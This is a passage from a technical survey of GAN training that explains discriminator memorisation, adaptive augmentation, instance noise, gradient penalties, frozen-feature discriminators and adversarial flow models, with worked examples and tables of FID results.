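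If that were the whole problem, a wider margin in the hinge loss should help, because more examples would keep contributing gradients. Margins up to three times wider didn't prevent training from collapsing, and still wider ones made it unstable. Shrinking the discriminator or randomly switching off some of its units (dropout) also made the results worse, although both should have reduced memorisation.

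More data seemed to help. BigGAN stayed stable for many hundreds of thousands of updates when trained on 292 million images from JFT-300M. At 2,048 images per update, 500,000 updates go through that dataset only about three and a half times, which leaves less opportunity to memorise it. But Brock and colleagues reported the held-out test only for ImageNet, so we can't tell whether reduced memorisation was why training stayed stable.

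### Scores that reveal the training set

The 50% figure depends on where the threshold between "real" and "generated" lies. A membership inference attack avoids this problem by ranking images. In *LOGAN*, Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) used the discriminator's scores to work out which images had been in a GAN's training set, and tested this on faces, small photographs of objects and medical images. The attacker scores a collection of candidates and guesses that the highest-scoring ones were training examples. This works only as far as the discriminator scores its training images above other real images, so success is direct evidence of memorisation.

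The defences Hayes and colleagues tried either failed or made the GAN much worse. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025) notes that a discriminator can reveal its training examples even when the generator generalises well.

### What a memorising discriminator teaches the generator

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of a collection of 70,000 faces. Every run started the same way, but eventually the FID stopped improving and began to rise, sooner when there were fewer training images. Around that point, the discriminator's scores for real and generated images no longer overlapped much, and its scores for held-out faces had become increasingly like its scores for generated ones.

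The gradients also became simpler. The discriminator came to rely on only a few features, so the generator could produce images that made no sense in other respects.

Memorisation can give the generator large gradients that don't help it improve. Suppose that 1,000 real and 1,000 generated samples alternate at equal distances along a segment of length 1. Both come from the same distribution, so the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and has zero slope. A discriminator that memorises the samples, outputting 0.99 on every real one and 0.01 on every generated one, must change its raw score by about 9.19 over each gap of 0.0005. Its slope between neighbours averages about 18,400 in magnitude and changes sign at every sample. A generated sample might receive a strong push to the left or the right, but neither direction would bring the two distributions closer.

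Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models*, proved a general version of this for overlapping distributions on a line. If a discriminator fits every sample almost perfectly, the expected squared error in its slope grows without limit as the number of samples rises or the permitted loss on each sample falls. The error is larger when the distributions overlap more. They use the discriminator's slope to correct a trained diffusion model while it generates an image, so memorisation can make the result worse than no correction.

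### Adaptive discriminator augmentation

Researchers usually keep image classifiers from memorising their training data through augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted, rotated or recoloured copies of each image. In a GAN, augmenting only the real images changes the distribution that the generator learns to match. Karras and colleagues instead applied random transformations to both real and generated images before they reached the discriminator, including during the generator's updates. The generator's gradient has to pass back through the transformations, so they must be differentiable.

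Zhao and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method, DiffAugment, and tested the effect of omitting a step. They trained BigGAN on all of CIFAR-10, with colour changes, shifts and blanked-out squares as the transformations.

| Images transformed | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 9.59 |
| Real images only | 49.38 |
| Real and generated images, in discriminator updates only | 126.96 |
| Real and generated images, in both networks' updates | 8.59 |

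When only the real images were transformed, the generator learned to produce odd colours and blank squares. When the transformations were left out of the generator's updates, the discriminator was more than 90% accurate on transformed images but less than 10% accurate on untransformed generated ones, so the generator fooled it without learning anything useful.

DiffAugment uses transformations of a fixed strength. Karras and colleagues found that the best strength depends on the amount of data and changes during training, so their method, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), adjusts it automatically:

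1. Start with p = 0, where p is the probability of applying each transformation. Every transformation uses the same p, and the program makes a separate random choice for each one and each image.
2. After every four batches, or 256 images, measure overfitting on the real training images.
3. If the measure is above its target, raise p by a small fixed amount. If it is below, lower p, but never below zero.

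Each adjustment changes p by roughly 0.0005, so p can rise from 0 to 1 over about 500,000 images.

Karras and colleagues tried two measures of overfitting. One compares the discriminator's average raw scores on training, held-out and generated images:

r_v = (training − held-out) / (training − generated).

If the averages are 2 for training images, −1 for held-out images and −2 for generated ones, r_v is 3/4. It is 0 when the held-out average equals the training average and 1 when it equals the generated average. But computing r_v requires setting aside real images, which is a drawback when there are few to train on.

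The other measure, r_t, is the average sign of the raw score on training images, counting +1 for positive and −1 for negative. Karras and colleagues chose this one, with a target of 0.6, which the discriminator reaches when it labels 80% of the training images real. It measures confidence rather than memorisation, since a discriminator that had found a genuine difference between real and generated images would also label nearly all the training images real.

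The full set contained 18 transformations, so even at p = 0.2 an image has only about a 2% chance of receiving none of them. With 2,000 training images, most of the benefit came from flips, rotations, shifts and other geometric changes. Colour changes helped slightly. Filtering, noise and blanked-out regions had little effect, so the final version left them out.

The next table compares StyleGAN2 trained from scratch on small datasets, with and without ADA. FID becomes biased and unreliable with so few real images, so the table also gives the kernel inception distance (KID), which compares features from the same kind of network without that bias. Lower is better for both, and the KID values are multiplied by 1,000.

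| Dataset | Training images | FID without ADA | FID with ADA | KID without ADA | KID with ADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in artworks | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 | 35.66 | 2.41 |
| Breast cancer tissue | 1,944 | 97.72 | 15.71 | 89.76 | 2.88 |
| Cats | about 5,000 | 5.13 | 3.55 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| Dogs | about 5,000 | 19.37 | 7.40 | 9.62 | 1.16 |
| Wild animals | about 5,000 | 3.48 | 3.05 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

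Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that augmentation works by reducing memorisation. Stronger transformations generally lowered their discriminator's accuracy on training images and raised it on held-out ones. By contrast, Karras and colleagues found that making the discriminator smaller usually harmed the results and didn't prevent overfitting, much as Brock and colleagues had found with BigGAN.

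### When transformations leak into the generated images

Augmentation can bias the generator if the transformations hide a difference between real and generated images. Suppose all real images are upright, and the augmentation rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability. The discriminator then cannot distinguish a generator that makes only upside-down images from one that makes upright images.

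Skipping the rotation some of the time removes the ambiguity in principle. If the program applies it with probability p, the share of real images that remain upright is

(1 − p) + p/4,

and each other orientation has a share of p/4. At p = 0.8, 40% of the real images are upright and 20% have each of the other orientations. The generator can match these shares only by producing upright images. At p = 0.99 the shares are 25.75% and 24.75%, so the correct answer is still unique, but the discriminator has to detect a difference of one percentage point.

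In experiments, the generator always learned the correct orientation when p was below about 0.85. Above that, it sometimes chose the wrong one early in training and only partly recovered. Karras and colleagues concluded that leaks are unlikely below p = 0.8. But the adaptive method doesn't enforce this limit, and with 2,000 faces it raised p close to 1 by the end of training. The FID had already started to worsen at about p = 0.5.

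Other augmentation methods can leak transformations into the generated images more easily. Balanced consistency regularisation trains the discriminator to give an image and its transformed copy the same score, so the generator isn't penalised for producing transformed images. When Karras and colleagues used it with small shifts, the generated faces were no longer properly centred, and the average of 10,000 of them was noticeably blurred. With ADA, the average face matched that of the real data.

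Augmentation can also make results worse when memorisation isn't the main problem. With a training set of 140,000 faces (70,000 originals and their mirror images), every category of augmentation worsened the FID.

### Early stopping and eventual memorisation

A discriminator that memorises the training data does not necessarily make the generator copy it, but a theoretical model shows how copying can eventually follow. In *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, Yang and E (2021) analysed a simplified GAN without a generator network. Training changes the generated probability density directly, so only the discriminator can prevent copying. The discriminator is a network with fixed random weights in its first layer and trained weights in its output layer, and a penalty limits its complexity.

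They proved that, with high probability, the Wasserstein distance between the true distribution and the model after training for time t on n examples is at most about

A/√t + Bt/√n,

where A and B don't depend on t or n. The A term shrinks as the model learns. The B term grows because the model gradually picks up accidental features of its training examples. The discriminator is slow to detect the difference between those examples and the distribution they came from, so this growth is slow at first.

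Training for a time proportional to n^(1/3) balances the two terms and gives an error proportional to n^(−1/6), apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes about 64 times as many examples, whatever the number of dimensions. Without restrictions on the data distribution, the best possible rate is about n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. For a picture with 12,288 values, halving the error at that rate would take about 2¹²²⁸⁸ times as many examples. Yang and E avoid this slow rate by assuming that a function of the same type as the discriminator can describe the difference between the true density and the starting density.

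If training never stops, a theoretical model of a GAN converges to the training examples. Real GANs may not, because the generator network limits which distributions training can reach, so training may settle on a different one. BigGAN also needed early stopping, but that was because its training collapsed, not because its images had become copies of the training data.

### Training the discriminator on noised data

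Adding noise to the discriminator's inputs is another way to make individual training examples harder to recognise. *ZeroDiff++* (Ye, Gowda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this narrows the gap between a discriminator's average scores on training and held-out data. The method multiplies each input by √a, where a is between 0 and 1, and adds Gaussian noise with variance 1 − a, as diffusion models do.

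The proof uses the Wasserstein distance between the training and held-out sets. Multiplying all the data by √a multiplies this distance by √a, and adding the same kind of noise to both sets can't increase it. For a discriminator with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the distance is an upper limit on the gap between its average scores on the two sets. With a = 0.25, this limit is therefore half what it was for clean data.

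The theorem doesn't show that noise reduces memorisation relative to useful discrimination. Lowering the upper limit on the gap doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, and the factor √a comes entirely from shrinking the data. The same argument also halves the limit on the gap between real and generated data, which is the signal used to train the generator. Noise may well reduce relative memorisation, though, by blurring individual examples more than broad differences.

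Ye and colleagues also measured the gap between the critic's scores for training and held-out examples in an existing GAN, f-VAEGAN. This GAN generates the 2,048 features that a trained network extracts from a photograph, instead of the photograph itself. The gap widened as training continued, and it was wider with less training data.

Campagne (2025), in *Galaxy Imaging with Generative Models*, also used fairly small models, training pairs of GANs on separate sets of 64 × 64 galaxy images. A test based on their discriminators indicated successful learning with larger datasets but gave less certain results with smaller ones, and datasets of fewer than about 100,000 images caused difficulties.

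For larger models, *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reports that enlarging the discriminator improved results more than enlarging the generator, and that training remained stable. This suggests that extra capacity to memorise doesn't necessarily make a GAN worse. But stable training doesn't rule out memorisation, since BigGAN's discriminators had memorised their training set before any collapse.

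## Limiting the discriminator with noise, slope penalties and fixed features

Augmentation makes memorisation harder, but a discriminator can still tell generated samples from data by a real difference too small for anyone to notice. Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this. Noise can hide small differences, a limit on the discriminator's slope restricts how much they can change its output, and a frozen feature network may discard them before the trained part of the discriminator can use them.

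### Instance noise

In *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution*, Sønderby, Caballero and colleagues (2016) trained a GAN to enlarge small pictures and found it unstable. To fix this, they used instance noise, which adds independent random noise to every pixel value of both real and generated pictures before the discriminator receives them.

They blamed the instability on supports that don't overlap, which let many discriminators with different slopes separate the samples almost equally well. Giving the discriminator some wrong labels, a common trick at the time, raises the loss of all these discriminators by about the same amount, so they remain almost equally good. Adding noise to the pictures spreads both distributions over the whole space, so only one discriminator is best.

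The two segments from the earlier example show the effect. The real data lie at height 0 and the generated samples at height d = 0.001. Suppose we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to both coordinates. The horizontal positions have the same distribution in both sources, so only the height y helps, and the best raw score is

s = log(p/q) = (d/σ²)(d/2 − y).

This is the same straight-line score as before, but its slope now has a definite value, d/σ².

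| Noise σ | Best discriminator's accuracy | Slope of its raw score | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | no limit | 0.693 |
| 0.0001 | over 99.999% | 100,000 | 0.693 |
| 0.001 | 69% | 1,000 | 0.111 |
| 0.01 | 52% | 10 | 0.00125 |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 0.1 | 0.0000125 |

Noise much weaker than the gap between generated samples and data has almost no effect. Noise ten times larger than the gap leaves the discriminator with a gentle slope that still points towards the data and shrinks to zero as the gap closes.

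Small differences are harder to hide in a picture. A copy that is 0.001 brighter in all 12,288 values lies about 0.111 from the original. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value has a standard deviation of only 0.01 along the line between them, so a discriminator that averages over the pixels can still tell the two apart almost perfectly. With noise of 0.1 per value, the discriminator would be right about 71% of the time.

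Sønderby and colleagues started training on ImageNet with that noise level, 0.1, and lowered it steadily to zero. They couldn't train these models stably without the noise. They had not tried the method on an ordinary GAN, which makes pictures from random codes. They also suggested lowering the noise at whatever rate keeps the best discriminator's loss constant. In the segment example, this means halving σ each time the gap halves.

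The right amount of noise is hard to know in advance because it depends on the distance between the two surfaces and on the discriminator's capacity, as Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*. A network can still draw a sharp boundary between the surfaces if there is too little noise, but they argue that too much makes the generator learn a noisy distribution instead of the intended one. In theory this need not happen, because two distributions blurred by the same Gaussian noise match only if the clean ones match. In practice, a discriminator that is right 50.2% of the time needs a great many samples to detect any difference, so the generator gets little help with details much fainter than the noise.

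### Why the generator's updates need noise too

Arjovsky and Bottou proposed the same remedy in parallel and worked out that the noise has to be added to the generated images as well as the real ones. If only the real images had noise, a discriminator could still separate them perfectly from the generator's thin surface.

Suppose instead that noise is added to both real and generated images while the discriminator trains, but the generator's updates use clean samples. Noisy samples have zero probability of landing exactly on the generator's surface, so the discriminator's mistakes there don't increase its loss. But the generator's update depends on the discriminator's slope at those points, and can easily lead towards adversarial examples. DiffAugment failed in much the same way when its transformations were left out of the generator's updates.

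When noise is added to the samples in both networks' updates, the generator learns from the discriminator's slope in regions where the discriminator has trained. If the discriminator is optimal, the gradient of the saturating loss equals that of twice the JSD between the noisy distributions. This gradient pulls each noisy generated sample towards real images and pushes it away from other generated ones. An image at distance r from the sample has a weight proportional to e^(−r²/2σ²), so the noise level σ also determines how far an image's influence reaches.

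A small divergence between noisy distributions also limits how far apart the clean ones can be. Theorem 3.3 states that

W(p, q) ≤ 2√V + 2C√JSD(p′, q′).

Here p and q are the clean data and generator distributions, W is the Wasserstein distance between them, and p′ and q′ are the same distributions with noise added. V is the average squared length of the noise vector across all pixels combined, and C is the diameter of a ball that contains both noisy distributions. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it must be clipped for such a ball to exist.

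The proof moves the probability mass in three stages. The first adds noise to the data, which moves the mass an average distance of at most √V. The second turns p′ into q′. The share of the mass that has to move in this stage is at most 2√JSD(p′, q′), and none of it needs to move further than C. The third removes the noise from the generated samples, which again moves the mass an average distance of at most √V.

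For the segments with σ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.1, a hundred times the true distance of 0.001. The bound is even looser for pictures, because a ball containing every possible 64 × 64 colour picture has a diameter of at least √12,288 ≈ 111. Even a divergence of 0.0001 then gives a second term of about 2.2.

The bound shrinks to zero only if both terms do. Lowering the noise reduces V, but it also exposes any remaining gap and raises the divergence again, as the table shows, so the generator has to keep improving as the noise fades. Arjovsky and Bottou expected noise to end worries about training schedules, since it makes a fully trained discriminator safe to learn from, but someone still has to choose how fast to reduce the noise.

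### What a slope cap does to a tiny gap

A Wasserstein critic receives clean samples but has a Lipschitz limit of 1, so its scores for two samples can't differ by more than the distance between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the simplest case, in which all real data lie at 0 and all generated samples lie at some t above it. The critic f(x) = −x is then the best possible, and its average scores for real and generated data differ by exactly t. For the two segments, a gap of 0.001 gives the critic a score difference of 0.001, whereas an ordinary discriminator could reach a nearly perfect loss with the same gap.

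The cap also means that the critic can respond more strongly to one difference only by responding less to others. Suppose every generated sample is off by 5 units in one coordinate, which people can see, and by 0.001 in another, which they can't. An unlimited discriminator could rely on the second coordinate alone. The best capped critic divides a total slope of 1 between them in proportion to the errors, so the smaller error gets a slope of 0.0002. Nearly all of the generator's update then goes towards fixing the visible error.

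If the large error disappears, the discriminator applies the full slope of 1 to the small one. A slope cap therefore prioritizes differences by size but, unlike noise, never hides them.

The critic's slope also doesn't fade with distance, so in theory, training the critic thoroughly does no harm. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a discriminator and a critic to their optima at telling two bell curves apart. The discriminator's output became flat and gave no useful gradient, while the critic's output became nearly a straight line between the two curves. When training generators, they used five critic updates per generator update.

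Weight clipping was the original way to cap the critic's slope. A loose clip made the critic slow to train because the weights took a long time to reach their limits, while a tight clip could make gradients vanish across many layers. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* explains that clipping also sets the slope limit at an unknown K that depends on the architecture, which multiplies the estimated distance by K.

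Arjovsky and colleagues argued that training the critic to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that a slope limit neither rules out mode collapse nor guarantees that a network finds the best critic.

### Gradient penalties

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, a method known as WGAN-GP. Each update picks random points on the straight lines between real and generated samples, measures the length of the critic's slope there, and subtracts

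λ × average of (slope − 1)²

from the critic's objective, with λ = 10 as the usual setting. This is a softer rule than the cap, because the critic may exceed a slope of 1 if the gain is worth the penalty, and it applies only along those lines. It also penalises slopes below 1.

Another type of penalty pushes slopes towards zero. R1 adds the average squared slope at real samples to the discriminator's loss, and R2 does the same at generated samples. Both usually accompany an ordinary discriminator loss instead of a Wasserstein one.

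We can calculate the best slope k under each method in the segment example if we assume that the score is linear in height. With WGAN-GP, the critic maximises kd − 10(k − 1)², so the best slope is 1 + d/20. With R1 at a weight of 1, the discriminator minimises 2 log(1 + e^(−kd/2)) + k², which gives a slope of about d/4 when the gap d is small.

| Method | Slope at a gap of 1 | Slope at a gap of 0.001 |
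|---|---|---|
| No limit | keeps growing | keeps growing |
| Instance noise, σ = 0.01 | 10,000 | 10 |
| WGAN-GP, λ = 10 | 1.05 | 1.00005 |
| R1, weight 1 | 0.235 | 0.00025 |

With R1, the discriminator gradient that trains the generator shrinks as the generated distribution approaches the data distribution, whereas with WGAN-GP its norm stays close to 1 until the two match. The shrinking gradient under R1 also helps keep the two networks from oscillating without converging.

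The similarity between R1 and noise in the table is expected. According to *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021), Roth and colleagues (2017) showed that a gradient penalty on the original GAN loss approximates the effect of adding noise to the samples.

The approximation fails if the discriminator's slope changes sharply within the gap. Arjovsky and Bottou's perfect discriminator is flat around every real and generated sample and changes only in between, so its R1 and R2 penalties are both zero. In principle, then, these penalties don't prevent perfect discrimination. They work to the extent that it is hard for a network to be flat at the samples and steep a fraction of a pixel level away. WGAN-GP measures slopes between the samples, so it would detect the jump.

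R3GAN, which Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues presented as a modern baseline in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2024), also relies on gradient penalties. Its loss, −log σ(a − b), depends only on how far the score a of a real image exceeds the score b of a generated one. The discriminator can always lower this loss by increasing the difference, so the penalties have to limit that increase.

### An eight-billion-parameter discriminator without its penalty

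In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested a slope penalty on a much larger scale. They turned a diffusion model that needed 25 steps into a generator that needed one. The generator and discriminator were both copies of the diffusion model, each with 36 transformer layers and 8 billion parameters. Adversarial training of the original model collapsed, so they first distilled it into a one-step generator with blurry output, then trained that generator adversarially. The discriminator worked on latent codes, which a separate decoder turns into pictures.

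R1 was impractical for a discriminator of this size. Training against a slope means differentiating the network twice, and standard software for spreading large models over many chips didn't support that. They used an approximation instead:

λ (D(x) − D(x + ε))²,

where D is the raw score, x a real sample and ε Gaussian noise with variance σ. For weak noise, the change in score is roughly the slope times the noise, so on average the term equals λσ times the squared slope. They set λ to 100 and σ to 0.01 for images and 0.1 for videos, which corresponds to ordinary R1 with weights of 1 and 10.

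The approximation can also penalize jumps near a real sample that R1 misses. If the discriminator is flat at the sample but jumps a short distance away, R1 is zero, while the noise often moves x across the jump and produces a large penalty.

Without this term, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero and the generator produced plain coloured plates. With it, the loss stayed above zero and training remained stable.

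We would expect this if a perfect discriminator gives the generator no useful direction. But the loss would also fall to zero if the generator had failed for another reason, because coloured plates are very easy to tell from photographs. The comparison shows that the penalty was necessary in this setup, but not which differences the discriminator used without it.

Even with the penalty, image quality began to decline after 350 generator updates, so Lin, Xia and colleagues kept the model from that point. In their user study, raters compared its one-step images with those of the original 25-step model. For visual fidelity, which includes detail and realism, the share preferring the one-step images was 37 percentage points higher than the share preferring the original's. For structural correctness, the original led by 13 points. One-step videos led by 10 points in fidelity but trailed by 39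 in structure.

### Discriminators built on frozen features

A discriminator can also use a network trained earlier for another purpose as its first stage. This frozen network h turns an image x into a list of features, and a small trainable part g turns the features into a score, g(h(x)). If two images have the same features, no g can separate them. The gradient reaches the generator through h, so it gives the generator no signal to change an image in ways that leave the features unchanged.

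This helps only if h ignores details that people can't see. Many trained networks respond to such details, and g can use any of them. The supports are also still thin in feature space. A generator with a 100-number code produces at most about 100 dimensions of variation in a space of, say, 1,000 features, so a perfect discriminator may well exist there too.

The generator may also go unpenalized for errors that h does not capture. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* warns that a generator can exploit a completely fixed criterion network and produce artefacts, and suggests training the criterion alongside the generator. Freezing h while training g is a compromise, since g can respond to new faults, but only if they affect the features.

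The evidence on freezing pretrained weights is mixed. In the study of pixel diffusion models, the best discriminator used frozen DINOv2 features, while discriminators trained from scratch barely helped. Lin, Xia and colleagues got better results by training all 8 billion parameters than by freezing the pretrained ones. Their discriminator also improved with depth, and combining features from three of its layers made the generated structures more accurate. The best discriminator in each study started from a pretrained network, so pretraining may matter more than whether the weights stay fixed. The networks and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison.

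### The similarity dilemma

Schäfer and colleagues argue that no choice of distance or divergence can explain why GANs work. Without a slope limit, a discriminator can always separate generated images from real ones, and its loss doesn't show whether the generator is good or bad. A slope limit prevents this by forcing similar images to have similar scores, but it requires a measure of similarity. No known formula matches human perception, and the usual choice, Euclidean distance between pixel values, matches it badly.

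Euclidean distance can be a poor measure of how different two pictures look. Suppose the columns of a 64 × 64 color picture, with three values per pixel, alternate between black and white. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1, so the Euclidean distance is √12,288 ≈ 111, the largest possible, though most people would call the two pictures the same. Covering one eye in a portrait with a patch of 10 × 10 pixels that changes each value there by 0.5 gives a distance of only √(300 × 0.25) ≈ 8.7. The output of a critic with a slope limit of 1 may therefore change almost thirteen times as much for the shift as for the covered eye.

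Researchers have tried other measures, including some that weight coarse and fine detail differently. Schäfer and colleagues argue that none of them captures perception well, which would explain why these variants haven't generally outperformed WGAN-GP. They also cite a comparison by Lucic and colleagues (2017), which gave many types of GAN the same tuning budget and found no systematic differences between them.

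Instance noise has the same problem. Whether noise hides a difference depends on the difference's Euclidean length, so it would hide the missing eye at a much lower noise level than the shifted stripes. Frozen features are more promising because they replace pixel distance with a learned measure of similarity, but that measure also misses some differences.

The dilemma is a strong objection to the idea that a slope limit alone is enough to guide the generator toward realistic images. It is a weaker objection to using slope limits in practice, because a critic doesn't have to react as strongly as the limit allows, and a convolutional network may naturally respond more to a missing eye than to shifted stripes. Schäfer and colleagues believe that GANs succeed by using the discriminator's built-in biases as a measure of similarity, but they attribute this to training the two networks together,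 not to the penalty.

### Whether Wasserstein GANs need the Wasserstein distance

If WGAN-GP worked because it minimised the Wasserstein distance, better estimates of that distance should give better pictures. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) tested whether WGAN-GP minimises the distance and whether better estimates of it give better pictures.

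They first checked how accurate the estimates were on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They computed the exact distance between the sets, 41.21, with a standard optimisation method. Then they trained a WGAN-GP critic on the same sets for 300,000 updates, far more than it would get between generator updates in normal training. After they corrected for the critic's actual slope, its estimate was about a tenth of the exact distance. Changing the penalty weight, batch size, learning rate and architecture didn't fix this.

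The test may have been unusually hard, since both sets came from the same collection. If the sets were chosen at random, a critic would have to learn which images belonged to which set. But the estimate was also poor in an easier case, where a generator learned eight clusters of points in a plane. At the end of training, the true distance was 6.92 times the critic's corrected value.

Stanczuk and colleagues then compared WGAN-GP with the c-transform, which replaces the slope penalty with a direct calculation on each batch. Both methods trained similar generators on celebrity faces. The c-transform estimated the distance between batches very accurately but produced blurry faces, while WGAN-GP produced realistic faces despite estimating the distance poorly. WGAN-GP's loss also didn't fall as its pictures improved, although Arjovsky and colleagues had found a close link between loss and quality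 in their experiments with weight clipping.

Part of the reason is that the distance is measured between batches. Two batches from the same distribution contain different images, so the distance between them is well above zero. Stanczuk and colleagues measured this error by drawing pairs of batches from a single 20-dimensional Gaussian. Even with 10,000 samples per batch, the distance was far from the correct value of zero. By extrapolation, reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

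The error in the batch estimate of the Wasserstein distance also favours blurry images over real ones. Stanczuk and colleagues found that a perfect generator, which outputs actual images from the dataset, scores worse on average than one that outputs the centres of clusters of similar images. These centres are blurry, but each is fairly close to many photographs. The full Wasserstein distance would still be lower for the perfect generator, since it is zero only for an exact match, so this failure comes from the batch estimate. Stanczuk and colleagues argue that small batches don't fully account for the blur, and that Euclidean distance between pixels is also a problem.

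They conclude that WGAN-GP succeeded because its penalty regularised the discriminator, perhaps helped by well-chosen training settings. This fits one half of the dilemma, because closely following a Euclidean distance produced worse pictures. It also suggests a way around the other half, since a slope penalty can keep a discriminator from exploiting tiny gaps even if the resulting score is useless as a measure of distance. Schäfer and colleagues consider explicit penalties less important. The comparison with the c-transform can't settle the disagreement, because both methods trained the generator and discriminator together.

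### Judging velocities without a gradient penalty

*Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* challenges the view that a strong discriminator needs noise or a slope penalty. It applies adversarial training to flow models, which turn noise into a picture gradually. Training mixes a real picture x with random noise z,

x_t = (1 − t)x + tz,

where t runs from 0 for the clean picture to 1 for pure noise. The mixture changes at the velocity z − x. The model sees only x_t and t and predicts the velocity, normally by minimising the squared error. To generate a picture, it starts from noise and follows its predicted velocities back to t = 0.

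Lin, Yang and colleagues replaced the squared error with a discriminator that judges velocities instead of finished pictures. A network D assigns a number to every position x_t and time t. The score of a proposed velocity v is the rate at which D changes when the position moves at that velocity:

S(v) = (slope of D with respect to x_t) · v + (rate of change of D with t).

The discriminator is trained with squared error to score real velocities +1 and the generator's velocities −1, while the generator is trained to get a score of +1. The score is linear in the velocity v, so it can't flatten out as a sigmoid does. As long as the generator's velocity is wrong, the best discriminator has a nonzero slope, which gives the generator a gradient.

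A calculation with one coordinate suggests why the slope might also stay moderate. Many combinations of picture and noise lead to the same x_t, so the real velocities at that point vary. Let s be their standard deviation and e the difference between their average and the generator's prediction. The best slope is then

2e / (e² + 2s²).

With s = 1 and an error of 0.001, the slope is about 0.001, whereas it would be 2,000 with no variation. Like instance noise, the natural spread of velocities thus keeps the slope small when the error is small.

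This protection is incomplete if some coordinate is the same in every real picture, as height is in the segment example. In that case, x_t determines the real velocity in that coordinate exactly, so s is zero there. The gradient still doesn't vanish, but it can become very large.

In the experiments, the method needed no gradient penalty. An earlier version, which scored samples at separate time steps, had relied on R1, R2, augmentation and periodic resets of the discriminator. Lin, Yang and colleagues kept only a weak penalty that stops the values of D from drifting. They continued training two pretrained flow models, SiT in latent space and JiT in pixel space, on ImageNet for ten epochs. As a control, they trained copies of both models for ten more epochs with the ordinary squared error and no discriminator.

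| Model | FID before | FID after ordinary training | FID after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 8.26 | 8.64 | 3.63 |
| JiT | 7.17 | 9.30 | 3.57 |

The control for SiT rules out extra training as the explanation for the improvement. It matched the number of epochs but not the computing time, since an adversarial epoch took about 4.8 times as long. The control for JiT is less reliable because Lin, Yang and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the original training. Recall rose from 0.67 to 0.69 for SiT and fell from 0.67 to 0.65 for JiT.

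These FIDs were measured without guidance, a common technique that pushes pictures more strongly towards their class label. With the best guidance setting for each version, the gains were smaller. SiT's FID fell from 2.06 to 1.53, and JiT's only from 1.86 to 1.80.

Training was still fragile. The successful SiT run used 16 discriminator updates per generator update. With 8 it diverged, ending at an FID of 295, while 32 gave 3.68. More discriminator training therefore made the run stable, the opposite of what we would expect if a well-trained discriminator caused the instability. A learning rate five times higher caused sudden jumps in gradient size and an FID of 284. The choice of loss mattered much less, since the non-saturating loss reached an FID of 3.54.

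The method therefore shows that a strong discriminator can train a generator without an explicit slope penalty, at least when the generator is already good. It doesn't show that an ordinary discriminator could do the same, because this discriminator's score is a linear function of velocity, which strictly limits what it can do with a small error. When Lin, Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model from scratch this way, it improved more slowly per epoch than one trained with the ordinary squared error.

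## How the two networks shape each other during training

The theorems about perfect discriminators assume a fixed generator, and many experiments on detectable differences train one network with the other frozen. In ordinary training, each generator update changes which differences the discriminator can use, and each discriminator update changes the direction of the generator's updates. Whether training converges, and to what kind of generator, depends on both the loss and how these updates interact.

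### One round of the loop

In each round, the discriminator picks up a difference between real and generated samples, the generator reduces it, and the discriminator moves on to another. Weber (2021), in *The Hidden Tasks of Generative Adversarial Networks*, split the generator's update into two steps. The first makes a target for each generated image x,

x′ = x − h × (slope of the generator's loss with respect to the pixels),

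where h is the step size. The target is the same image with a slight change that makes the discriminator rate it as more real. The second step fits the generator to these targets by least squares. Weber proved that this gives exactly the same weight update as ordinary GAN training, whichever loss the GAN uses. Adversarial examples come from the same kind of calculation, so a target may look no better than the image it replaces.

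The generator usually can't reach its targets, because each of its weights affects many pixels. Suppose a generator has a single weight b and draws two pixels, both of brightness b. If the discriminator's score rises as the first pixel brightens and doesn't depend on the second, the update brightens both. If the score rises as the first pixel brightens and falls equally fast as the second brightens, the two effects cancel and b doesn't change. This generator can't remove that difference between the pixels, so the discriminator can keep detecting it throughout training.

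Once the generator has removed a difference, the discriminator can no longer use it to lower its loss. Later updates strengthen the discriminator's response to remaining differences, or to new ones that the generator's changes introduced. Over several such rounds, Pathak and Dufour's generators replaced the traces that earlier classifiers had relied on with different ones.

A discriminator's score can also miss errors that cancel out. If the score is the sum of two pixels, a picture that is 0.1 too bright in one and 0.1 too dark in the other gets the same score as a correct picture. In work on continuous adversarial flow models, Lin and colleagues point out that a generator may exploit such errors until the discriminator changes to counter them, which slows convergence. For training from scratch, they added a term that favours the smallest velocity among those with equal scores.

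### A GAN with one parameter on each side

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the training loop to two numbers, θ for the generator and ψ for the discriminator. In this model, called the Dirac-GAN, every real sample is at 0 and every generated sample is at θ. The discriminator gives a point x the raw score ψx, so ψ is the slope of the score. Training should end at θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the generated samples match the data and every point gets a score of 0.

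The example keeps the main difficulty of thin supports, since the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 whenever θ isn't zero. Using a linear score doesn't limit the discriminator here, because its best loss gives the same divergence, up to constants, as the best loss of any discriminator.

With the saturating loss and very small steps, the two numbers change at the rates

θ: ψσ(ψθ)

ψ: −θσ(ψθ),

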